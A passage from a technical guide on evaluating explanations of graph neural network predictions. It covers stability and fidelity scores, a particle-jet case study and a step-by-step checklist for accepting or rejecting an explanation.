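The stability score can be misleadingly high. It is one minus half the distance between the two masks after scaling each to length 1. Two masks with random weights between 0.45 and 0.55 would score about 0.96, because nearly uniform masks point in nearly the same direction. GNNExplainer's edge stability in node classification was also 0.96, so its top-ranked edges could change completely between runs even though the score is above the recommended minimum of 0.80. Comparing the top-ranked edges directly is a better test.

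The comparison leaves out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, because Nerini and colleagues included only methods that had an explicit open-source licence, supported every task and scored both edges and features. It therefore cannot show that simple gradients beat a subgraph search, and earlier comparisons disagree on whether they do. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, SubgraphX came first in one study on real data and in another on synthetic data, but simple gradients did best in a study of ten real datasets and in one on malware. One group turned its results into a decision tree for choosing an explainer, then found that a method outside the tree did best on a new dataset. It makes sense to start with a signed gradient, which takes 0.02 seconds, and to use a slower method only if it does better on the model at hand.

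### A scientific use: particle jets

Patel and Ganguly used explainers to find out what networks have learned about jets, the sprays of particles from proton collisions. In their graphs, each node is a point where one particle splits into two. The networks have to distinguish ordinary jets from jets produced by a Higgs boson, which contain two hard prongs, and from jets produced by a top quark, which contain three. The study combined three networks with three explainers: GNNExplainer, GNNShap, which estimates Shapley values for edges, and GradCAM, which weights a network's internal activations by their gradients.

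In tests of GNNShap on a network called Particle Transformer, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ was close to 1 and $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ was close to 0 for most Higgs and top jets. By these scores, the selected splittings were both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. For ordinary jets, both scores were close to 0, so removing the selected splittings made almost no difference to the prediction.

Patel and Ganguly explain this physically. They argue that an ordinary jet has no single decisive splitting, so the evidence lies in the whole pattern of soft radiation and no small subgraph matters more than the rest. This is plausible, but the default-class pitfall would produce the same scores. If the network labels a jet "ordinary" whenever it finds no hard prongs, removing or keeping any part of an ordinary jet leaves the label unchanged. One could test the physical explanation by running the network on ordinary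 jets with most of their soft radiation removed. If the evidence lies in the overall pattern, the network's confidence should fall.

They also compared the explanations with quantities that physicists already use to describe jets. For each property of the splittings, they took an average weighted by the explainer's scores and correlated it with those quantities. GNNShap on Particle Transformer gave the highest correlation, 0.65, between the weighted average momentum scale of the splittings and a standard measure of two-prong structure. On the other two networks, GNNExplainer or GradCAM sometimes gave the strongest correlations, so the physical interpretation depended on the choice of explainer.

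These correlations also need to be compared with those from equal weights. Jets with two hard prongs contain splittings with different momentum scales whatever weights one uses, so a plain average might correlate with the two-prong measure too. Patel and Ganguly treat the near-zero correlations for the angle around the jet's axis as a check on their method, since physical symmetry makes that angle uninformative. This check would not expose a bad explainer, because the same symmetry would give near-zero correlations with random weights.

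### A checklist for accepting or rejecting an explanation

The order below puts cheap tests that can end the matter early before expensive ones.

1. Write down what the explanation claims. "These edges are enough for the class" and "the class would change without these edges" need different tests. Fix the target class, the output measure, the kind of removal and whether one direction of an edge or both will go. Reject any fidelity score that comes without this information.
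2. Check for a default class. Run the model on the graph without edges, and on a few graphs that lack any evidence for the class. If the prediction and its confidence stay about the same, do not accept a subgraph as the reason for it.
3. Repeat the explanation. Use new random starts, or retrain a shared explainer, and compare the top-ranked edges. Keep only the edges that return, unless the alternatives turn out to be redundant reasons.
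4. Turn the scores into an actual subgraph and compute both fidelity scores. If the claim is about sufficiency, a poor $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ counts against it. If it is about necessity, a poor $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ does.
5. Compute the same scores for at least 100 random subgraphs of the same size, and for the edges with the highest signed gradients. If more than about five of the random subgraphs do as well, reject the explanation. If the gradient does as well, use the gradient.
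6. Repeat the tests with partial deletions. If the explanation passes under full deletion and fails under partial deletion, or the reverse, look for unfamiliar graphs and joint effects before deciding.
7. Remove the edges of the explanation one at a time, then in pairs if there are few enough. Drop those that make no difference in any combination. This catches the padding that fidelity scores ignore.
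8. Look for a second reason. Delete the explanation and, if the class survives, explain the prediction on what remains. Two separate sufficient subgraphs are a better answer than either one alone.
9. If the model produces its own explanations, test the extractor and classifier together with EST, which adds random parts of the graph back to the explanation, to catch explanations that merely encode the class.
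10. Only now compare the explanation with what experts expect. A mismatch is not a reason to reject an explanation that passed the other tests, because it may have exposed a shortcut in the model. A match does not rescue one that failed.
11. Before using an explainer routinely, repeat the tests on a sample of predictions that includes confident and uncertain ones. Nerini and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 for a first assessment and 200 to 500 before deployment, with a pertinence of at least 0.6. Repeat the assessment whenever someone retrains the model or the data change.
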